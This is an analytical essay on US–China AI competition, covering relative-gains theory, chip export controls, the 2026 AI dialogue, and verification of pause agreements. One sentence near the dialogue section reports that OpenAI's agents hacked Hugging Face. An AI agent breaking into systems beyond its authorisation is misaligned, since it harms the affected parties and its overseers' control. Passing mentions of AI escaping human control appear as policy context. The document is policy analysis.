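The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race because such a race is dangerous, and the payoff from racing alone because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. With these changes, a state that is sure its rival will hold back has nothing to gain by racing.

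But the state loses nothing by racing either, and it does better to race if its rival does, so even a slight doubt about the rival gives it a reason to race. Any concern for relative gains does too, because racing alone leaves the state 3 ahead, which makes that outcome worth 3 + 3*k* under Grieco's formula.

The table may overstate the incentive to race, however. If a lead is harder to use, the state that falls behind should suffer less, but its payoff in the table stays at 0. If that payoff rose above 1, a state with no concern for relative gains would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

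Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. They rely more on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival would hold back if the state raced. With the revised payoffs, the state should hold back if doing so would raise that chance above 47%. The case against racing therefore depends on how much one government's restraint influences the other.

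### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues reject racing because of the dangers of defeat, war and loss of control. They doubt that either the United States or China would start a war over superintelligence, but they think one might if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They compare this to the risk the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan makes this danger worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

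Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would make AI safer because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first, and would either give in to American pressure or could be disarmed without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, which they doubt.

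A government could understand all this and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The slogan expresses fear of communist rule, not a wish to be ahead, so it reflects instrumental concern. That fear justifies the gamble only if falling behind in AI would lead to something like foreign rule.

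In the earlier example of a single programme, success is worth 1 and catastrophe is a loss of 100. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will build the AI safely if the government does not. A 10% risk of catastrophe is then worth taking only if the rival's victory would be a loss of more than about 18. Losing some influence over Taiwan probably wouldn't be that bad for the United States, but losing its own independence might be.

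### When accidents consume the winnings

Even a government that wants to be ahead gains nothing from an AI it cannot control. Lesser accidents could also leave it behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that long-run success depends on how much benefit a country gets from AI after subtracting the damage AI causes. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles accidents better could overtake the one that built it first.

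Suppose AI brings each country 10 units of benefit a year, and the follower starts five years after the leader but has 5% lower accident costs. Jackson uses the same 5% advantage in his illustration.

| Leader's accident costs per year | When the follower's total gains overtake the leader's |
|---|---|
| 2 | After about 400 years |
| 9 | After about 16 years |
| 10.2 | Before the follower even starts |

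Careful management therefore wins the race only if accidents cancel nearly all the benefits or outweigh them, as in the last row. Even 16 years might be too long to wait if the leader could use its early gains to coerce the follower. Jackson also notes that severe accidents would probably spread across borders, and then they might not narrow the gap at all.

Whether the reply persuades a government that seeks relative gains depends on who suffers the damage. If an escaped AI would destroy both countries, a government that cared only about the gap between them would still race alone, since it would end up ahead of its rival if the AI worked and equal to it if the AI did not. But a government that also valued its country's survival would have a strong reason to stop.

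### How much risk does fear of domination justify?

The next table again assumes the single programme and a 50% chance that the rival will otherwise build the AI safely. It shows the largest risk of catastrophe that a government should accept if it does not care about relative gains and success would remove the danger its rival poses.

| Chance that the rival could turn its lead into domination | If domination is a loss of 30 | If domination is a loss of 100 |
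|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 50% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 26% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence, the lower rows fit the United States and China better. Including losses less severe than domination would raise the acceptable risk a little. For example, if the rival could not dominate the country but would certainly use its lead to extract concessions worth 2, the acceptable risk would be 2% instead of 1%.

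Theft and imitation further reduce the risk a government would accept, because a rival that soon catches up is still a danger. If success removed only half of that danger, the acceptable risk would fall from the 16% in the table to about 9%.

In the earlier two-state game, such a government had reason to join a race only if it expected to lose more than 19.2 by being left behind. If domination is a loss of 30, the government would have to believe there was more than a 64% chance that its rival could turn a lead into domination. If domination is as bad as catastrophe, a chance of just over 19% would be enough. A regime that expects a victorious rival to overthrow it could therefore have reason to race even if it thought Fearon was probably right.

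These doubts about domination would restrain a government less if it values the lead for its own sake. In the single-programme example, a government with a *k* of 1 accepted a 2.9% risk even though its rival posed no threat. Better submarines or stronger command systems would not lower that figure.

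## Does concern for national position explain American and Chinese AI policy?

American officials say they want to stay ahead of China in AI. But they could want this for several reasons, and their policy has been less consistent than their words. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, loosened the restrictions and tightened them again. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it is not clear that it is hurrying to build superintelligence.

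Fear of what a rival could do explains much of both countries' chip policy, and domestic politics probably explains some of the sudden changes in it. Neither government has yet made a decision that can be explained only by a desire to lead for its own sake, although the record doesn't rule out that motive.

### Four explanations

A government could take risks with AI without caring about its national position. It might not believe the danger is real, or it might be giving in to companies and officials who cite the rival to justify what they already want. The table compares these two explanations with intrinsic and instrumental concern for position.

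| Explanation | If the rival offers restraint | If the risk looks larger | If the lead shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for standing | Uses the chance to get further ahead | Slows only when the danger outweighs the value of being first | Speeds up, even where a lead has no practical use |
| Fear of coercion | Slows too, if it can check | Wants both sides to slow, but keeps up with a rival that won't | Speeds up in whatever the rival could use against it |
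| Disbelief in the risk | Sees little point in slowing | Takes precautions once persuaded | Has no new reason to change its safety rules |
| Domestic interests | Casts doubt on the offer, or finds another argument | Accepts cheap rules and resists costly ones | Demands subsidies and lighter rules |

More than one explanation can be true of the same government. Officials who fear China may also doubt that AI could escape human control, which makes them easier for a company to persuade. That doubt can explain why a government doesn't slow down AI development, but not why it stops its own firms from selling chips to China.

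### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said that in technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence.

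In the worked example of Powell's argument, a state had no reason to mind a rival's lead until the lead passed a certain size. A government that feared only attack, and knew what that size was, would want just enough of an advantage to be safe. Sullivan's aim sounds more like a wish to be ahead. But nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be dangerous, so a cautious government might also want as large a lead as it could get.

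The choice of goods covered by the American export controls fits fear of how China would use them better than concern for national standing. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A government that wanted the widest possible gap in everything would have restricted far more trade, but American goods trade with China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022.

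The controls cost American firms a lot of money. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues estimated in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that American export controls aimed at China had reduced the market value of the affected suppliers by about $130 billion.

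This is stronger evidence of sacrifice than the disputes with Japan, because Washington gave up large and fairly certain sales. But like the Cold War controls on sales to the Soviet bloc, it can't settle the dispute between neorealists and neoliberals, because the United States might have to fight China over Taiwan.

### Selling chips to the rival

In July 2025, three months after restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Trump administration said it would allow them again. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

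Suppose a sale of chips is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. Under Grieco's formula, the US government should refuse the sale if its *k*, the weight it puts on the gap between the two gains, is above one-half. If nothing else changed, Washington's *k* must have fallen from above one-half in April to below it by December, which would be odd if its concern about position were settled.

However, officials may have changed their minds about what a ban would do. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as arguing that if the Americans don't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves". Suppose a ban would lead China to make chips worth 2.5 to it. Selling would then add only 0.5 to China's position but 1 to America's, so a government should sell however high its *k* is. A government that cared intensely about its lead could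 therefore support either a ban or sales, depending on how soon it thought China could replace American chips.

Members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about this policy. KJZZ describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, a ban would hold China back for longer than Trump's argument implies.

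On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, with new restrictions covering data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If enforcement closed both routes, which is unlikely, and China found no substitute, it would lose roughly 40% of the forecast total.

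The size of the American lead seems to explain only some of the changes in US controls. If policy followed the lead, Washington would have tightened controls when China caught up and relaxed them when China fell behind. Early 2025 fits this pattern quite well. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, Trump called it a "wake-up call", and the H20 restrictions came in April. But the government reversed them in July without any obvious growth in the American lead. In November 2026 it tightened controls around the time that Trump was claiming that the United States led "by a lot", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

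The timing of the new rules in November fits domestic politics better. They came after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections and after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times reports that both events gave more influence to politicians who wanted a harder line. However, these politicians were already worried about China, so the election and the scandal can explain why they won that month but not why they wanted chip controls.

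### China as an argument

AI companies have used competition with China to argue for very different policies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws and to let them train on copyrighted material, citing China in both cases. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, arguing that bans would help its Chinese competitor Huawei. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wanted stricter chip controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

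The argument is older than the AI boom. In 2018 a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, describes technology actors as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Rendall and colleagues draw on this work to argue that the industry does much of the lobbying for a race. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. They think some people who promote the race narrative believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the danger.

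Lobbying seems to have affected some decisions. Huang met Trump at the White House in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would allow H20 sales again. But lobbying does not explain the original controls well. Sullivan gave his speech ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were talking about a race to superintelligence. The controls also hurt the American chip industry. Nvidia's argument that a ban helps Huawei is self-interested but could still be true, since Nvidia would profit from selling to China either way.

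The companies evidently think the people they lobby care about China, or they would choose a different argument. A government that acted only on companies' interests would not need to care about China.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China's State Council, in its 2017 plan for AI, called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is a goal about relative position. But a country can lead in innovation without building a system far more capable than people, and the plan also called for laws, ethical standards and safety supervision.

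China's more recent plans emphasize using AI. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council wants more than 70% of relevant users to adopt AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets concern how widely people use AI, not how powerful the best system is.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the narrative of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in his book chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026).

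The Chinese government's ambitions for AI may be greater than its public behaviour suggests. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Their ambitions are not government policy, but Beijing has a lot of influence over both companies and could adopt their goals. A government could also run a secret programme. And China may be holding back because it lacks chips, in which case its public behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more.

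China's response to the H200 is a partial test, because a government in a desperate race should want all the computing power it can get. Yet Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" while China tried to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times. He has an interest in describing American policy as harmless, and Chinese firms could still rent better chips abroad. But if he is right, China has given up some capability now to depend less on a rival later.

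That choice fits fear of coercion well, because the United States has already coerced China. For four years it has used its position in the chip supply chain to slow China down. China has similar leverage over the United States through gallium, germanium and other minerals that chip and weapons makers need. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of export curbs on these minerals, although its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules.

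Domestic interests could explain some of this too. Huawei gains when Chinese firms stop buying from Nvidia. The Straits Times also suggests that stable relations with Washington are more valuable to Xi Jinping because he faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

China may not be racing now, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it could feel forced to if the United States acts as though a race is under way. In the earlier two-state game, a state that feared only domination would pause if it thought its rival was at least 37% likely to pause. American talk of dominance might lead a Chinese government with that fear to think an American pause less likely.

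### What changed when the risk looked larger?

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this to winning the space race, which suggests some interest in prestige, but a government with no concern for standing would also want the benefits it lists.

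On safety, the plan called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for the government to test advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These risks come mostly from people misusing AI. The plan devoted much less space to AI escaping human control, perhaps because the government doubted the danger or gave it a lower priority.

Some senior American officials seemed to doubt that AI was very dangerous. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's models were improving fast enough to leave the others behind. People who hold this view would build AI quickly even without competition from China.

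In September 2026, when prominent figures in the AI industry called for a slower pace, Trump refused. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails at his meeting with Xi that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that concern about position made the American government less willing to reduce AI risk. It doesn't show which kind of concern Trump had. He could have wanted the glory of winning, feared subjection to a rival, or expected the winner to make more money.

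By November his tone had changed. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ notes that he gave no details, and that he was under pressure from a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also opposed unlimited growth in data centres. He may have changed his tone because of the danger or because of the political pressure.

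The precautions the US government has taken at home are fairly modest. Under its accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of this requires a company to train less powerful models. Governments usually try modest measures before demanding ones, so these precautions fit all four explanations about equally well.

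Trump also gave a reason for limiting regulation that was based on absolute gains and unrelated to China. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Jones's planner likewise accepted some danger in return for wealth, despite having no rival. A government that worried about China would have an extra reason to take the risk, though.

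China's safety rules have sometimes slowed its companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment, and Baidu could not open its chatbot to the general public until nine months after ChatGPT's release. Catching up with the Americans was evidently not Beijing's only priority. But the rules were largely meant to keep politically unwelcome content from the public, and they do not cover systems that a developer keeps for its own use. The government also softened them before they took effect. An early draft required AI output to be true and accurate, while the final version called for providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate.

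A Chinese safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, though companies don't have to follow it. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump at their November meeting that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". So the Chinese government at least acknowledges the danger, but has not publicly said how much growth it would give up to reduce it.

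### What came of the 2026 dialogue?

The two governments have begun to talk about the risks they share. In May 2026, when Trump met Xi in Beijing, Bessent said the countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. He added that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). His explanation matches the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a larger gap makes the leading state more willing to pause, although talking is much easier than pausing. It also implies that Washington might lose interest in talks if its lead shrank.

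The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue in September, as part of the trade talks described in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese announcement is almost identical to the American one in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), except that Washington calls AI "Super Intelligence". In both, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries commit to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to meet again in November.

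Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next dialogue for 27 November. It is not publicly clear what, if anything, that meeting produced.

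The clearest result of the month came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry referred only to human control of AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

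Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an existing idea to other military operations. Keeping to it could slow the two armed forces' decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have been trying to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries can. Neither government has announced any way to check whether the other complies.

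These agreements are evidence against the simplest relative-gains view, since a government that cared only about the gap would not set up a channel for dealing with shared dangers. But neither country has promised to train smaller models, delay a release or give up an advantage, so the talks are weak evidence of how large a *k* either government has.

Both countries also kept competing while they talked. The Commerce Department issued its new chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The reason he gave for keeping American companies ahead was security rather than prestige, since he said they offered the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July.

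### Would either government stop if the other did?

Neither government has yet had to respond to verified restraint by its rival. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, days after the American action plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. But joining the organisation would not have stopped China from developing more powerful AI, so we can't infer from American scepticism about it how Washington would respond if China halted its most dangerous work and let inspectors confirm it.

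In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might carry on, and Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A government that fears domination would reason this way, and his answer leaves open the possibility of a pause if China paused too.

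But one interview is weak evidence. Politicians have reasons to describe their motives as defensive, because voters and allies will accept danger more readily to protect themselves than to gain prestige. Chinese officials likewise lose little by calling for cooperation when nobody has asked them to stop anything. Either government might raise new objections if a real halt were on offer, and its companies would encourage it to.

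As the two-state game illustrated, a government that feared only its rival's AI would stop racing if the rival verifiably stopped. But if the American government kept racing after China had verifiably stopped, it would not necessarily value being first for its own sake. It might expect enormous benefits from AI, doubt the danger, or be unwilling to anger companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars. The last two explanations would become less likely if it also made those companies pay for expensive safety measures. It would still be hard to tell whether the government wanted status or the wealth and longer lives that AI might bring.

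## Can governments that watch each other's gains agree to limit AI risk?

Two governments that care about relative gains can still agree to limit AI risk, but some safety measures are much easier to agree on than others. A hotline for reporting AI incidents hardly affects who is ahead, while a pause in development could affect it a great deal.

### What each measure does to the gap

| Measure | Effect on the gap | Leader's likely view | Follower's likely view |
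|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline, or matching tests of each country's own models | Little or none | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Sharing safety techniques that also improve capability | Helps whichever side knew less, usually the follower | Wary | Keen |
| Pause in building more capable AI | Freezes it | Keen if the follower is catching up | Wary if it is catching up |

The United States and China have agreed in principle to set up an incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A warning sent through the channel doesn't put either country ahead, but it can reveal a new model's capabilities. Triolo therefore thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how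 the two sides protect sensitive information.

Requiring the same tests in both countries can also slightly affect the gap between them. If the tests delay every new model by two months in both countries, a six-month gap stays the same. But if the follower has fewer skilled testers and needs four months instead of two, the gap grows to eight months.

Sharing safety techniques is harder, because many of them also make AI more useful. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the follower's AI will cause a disaster that does 100 units of harm to each country. Making the AI 25% safer cuts the chance to 3%, which reduces the expected harm to each country by 1 unit. If the extra capability benefits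 the follower by another 0.4 units, the leader should share the technique unless its *k* (the weight it puts on the gap) is above 2.5. If the chance of disaster were only 0.4%, the leader would refuse at any *k* above 0.25. The leader's willingness to share depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the follower's AI is.

A pause would freeze the current lead, so each government has to compare that lead with the one it would expect without a pause. In the next table, the leader is 4 units ahead, and the reduction in shared danger is worth 1 to each country.

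| What would happen to the lead without a pause | Value of a pause to the leader | Value of a pause to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 1 | 1 + 3*k* | 1 − 3*k* |
| Stays at 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Grows to 6 | 1 − 2*k* | 1 + 2*k* |

A follower that expects to catch up refuses the pause if its *k* is above one-third, and a leader that expects to pull away refuses if its *k* is above one-half. Both may refuse if each is optimistic about its own prospects. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, similarly thinks cooperation between the United States and China is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

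### Agreeing on terms comes before enforcing them

An agreement to limit AI could take many forms. For example, the United States and China could accept the same cap on computing power, or each could freeze its own at the current level. China, which has less, would presumably prefer equal caps, while the United States would prefer a freeze. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that scholars had neglected the stage in which states bargain over which agreement to enforce.

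In his model, each of two states first holds out for the terms it prefers. Once one gives way, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could cheat on the agreement. Patience makes the agreement easier to enforce, as neoliberals had argued. But patient states also hold out longer for good terms, because they place more value on the benefits those terms will bring over time.

Suppose an agreement creates a benefit of 1 a year and the states must choose between two ways of dividing it. Until they agree, each loses 0.5 a year. The table shows the average delay, calculated with Fearon's formula, when neither side concedes immediately.

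| The two possible divisions | Discount rate of 10% a year | Discount rate of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 1.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 80–20 or 20–80 | 4.3 years | 21 years |

If each side lost 2 a year without an agreement instead of 0.5, the longest delay would fall from 21 years to about 7. Two governments that think AI is already dangerous should therefore settle sooner. Even so, a delay of several years might last longer than the race.

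States also need better monitoring to sustain uneven terms, because the side with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat. Suppose a state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side notices. Cooperation then ends, and each side again loses 0.5 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, an even split can last if the states detect cheating within 5.1 years. If one side gets only a fifth of the benefit, they must detect it within 3.3 years.

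Fearon distinguishes this bargaining problem from the relative-gains problem. On his account, relative gains prevent a mutually beneficial deal only if the states can't promise not to exploit an advantage later and also can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves the current balance of power. He complained that realists had never explained why states couldn't divide the benefits this way.

One way to reach an agreement is for the leader to compensate the follower. In the first row of the pause table, if both governments have a *k* of 0.5, the pause is worth 2.5 to the leader and −0.5 to the follower. Any payment between 0.25 and 1.25 from the leader to the follower would make both prefer the pause.

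However, the leader would have to choose carefully what to offer the follower in return. Advanced chips would help the follower catch up, while tariff cuts would add less to its military power. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* describes plans for mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. An extra cut by one side could compensate the other for accepting less favourable terms on AI.

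Sheehan opposes loosening American chip controls in exchange for Chinese work on AI safety. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government won't make if it is acting only to fulfill its side of a trade. This seems right about research and testing, where poor effort is hard to detect. It is less persuasive about a pause, because switching off chips has the same effect even if a government does it reluctantly.

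### How the superpowers agreed to limit missiles

In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and American officials said they couldn't enforce arms limits without them. Khrushchev did not believe American promises that inspectors would not spy, and he told the diplomat Averell Harriman that nothing could stop them from doing so.

Satellites later let each country count many of the other's missiles without entering its territory. This helped make possible the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and produced their first agreements in 1972. Fearon argues that the main obstacle by then was disagreement over terms, especially which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

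The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to equal limits on missile defences and unequal limits on missiles. Each could build defences at two sites. Under a separate five-year agreement, the Soviet Union could have about 2,350 long-range missile launchers and the United States about 1,700. The Americans could accept fewer launchers because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement limited neither, so each side kept an advantage that partly made up for the other's.

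The compromise's unequal limits angered some members of Congress, and Congress asked for equal limits in future treaties. Both countries later added thousands of warheads to the missiles they were allowed. An AI agreement that capped chips would leave a similar loophole, because researchers could still get more out of each chip, which would benefit the country with the better researchers.

The case also gives reason to doubt stated objections to verification. Fearon notes that American military officers who said SALT would be hard to monitor often simply disliked its terms. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to continue the arms race because he thought the Soviet economy could not sustain it indefinitely. An American official who expected China to run short of chips might want to keep competing on AI for the same reason, but find it more convenient to cite problems with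 inspection.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) may be the closest precedent for limiting AI, because it combined detailed technical requirements with sophisticated verification. Such agreements can break down. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in START's successor, New START, and accused the United States of non-compliance.

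### What people propose now

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that the two governments can make a binding agreement with real force at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each works on safety for its own security, whatever the other does. They would share some methods for testing whether a model can, for example, help design a new pathogen or evade human control. Americans could also learn from Chinese officials' experience of requiring companies to register and test models.

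Officials would also learn how seriously the other side takes the danger. Sheehan argues that without information, each side will assume the other is racing recklessly. Detailed technical discussion tends to reveal whether someone has thought hard about a problem, so neither side has to trust the other's promises. Even modest evidence of this kind might help persuade a government that would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same.

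Sheehan's proposal would probably be easy for two governments concerned with relative gains to accept, because neither would have to give up its position. But for the same reason, it would do little to slow a race. Each government would also choose its own level of safety and would have no reason to consider the harm an accident could do to the other country. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient.

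Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot stop it from building very powerful AI. They write that both countries want humanity to survive and that their interests differ mainly over relative gains and the distribution of power. They suggest that the United States reassure Chinese leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, because those leaders might otherwise cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

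Such reassurance could help a lot if it worked, because a government that fears defeat less needs less confidence in its rival before it will pause. But Chinese leaders might not believe the promise, since a later president could break it. Brundage and Werner also suggest steps that would be visible now, such as paying to fix security flaws in open-source software that everyone uses.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race. One country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, so both can benefit from commercial progress and from avoiding mistakes. They call for international institutions that can settle disputes, and for medium-sized powers such as India, France and Saudi Arabia to take part.

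Their argument holds for much of the economy but not for military position, since two countries can't both be ahead. Enough concern for relative gains would also turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Bringing in more countries could weaken that concern, as Snidal argued, but only if the added countries were strong enough to be serious competitors.

### Would verification reveal secrets?

An inspector who checks whether a data centre is training a forbidden model might learn how its owner trains permitted ones. Knowing where a country keeps its chips would also help an enemy attack them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

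*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including ways to find secret projects and monitor declared chips, and ranks them partly by how much they intrude on privacy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, partly through their intelligence agencies. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or similar means of checking, a rule borrowed from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Satellites can locate a large data centre but can't show what it is computing.

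Chips could supply some of that information themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with an added processor that can prove certain facts about how someone has used them, so inspectors might not need to see everything else. Each country might fear that the other had built in a hidden way to bypass the processor. One solution is to fit each chip with two security processors, one from each country, and lock the chip if their results differ.

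Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of those. If someone had tampered with only 100, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling is therefore better at catching a large secret training programme than at preventing the theft of a model, which might take only one compromised device.

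### Would it come too late?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly restarts can overtake the leader, so inspectors have less time to catch it. The table shows how intensive inspection must be to deter cheating, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme.

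| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

In Gan's example, cooperation is worth enough for the two governments to pay for a rate of up to 0.056, so they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. The pause can last 25.5 months if they also commit to equal safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Some proposals would need far longer, such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which includes a five-year pause.

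These figures depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan leaves out the security that governments could lose by revealing secrets. In the example, cooperation is worth 1.5 to each government before it pays for monitoring. If each also lost 0.5 in security by being open, the pause could last only about six months. If each lost more than about 0.64, they couldn't sustain a pause at all.

The detection rate in the first row gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching the follower in time. This is enough to deter the follower, which would lose a lot if caught. But a leader that feared domination might not accept a 68% chance that cheating would succeed. To have a 90% chance of catching a cheat, the governments would need a detection rate of 0.19, more than three times what they are willing to pay for.

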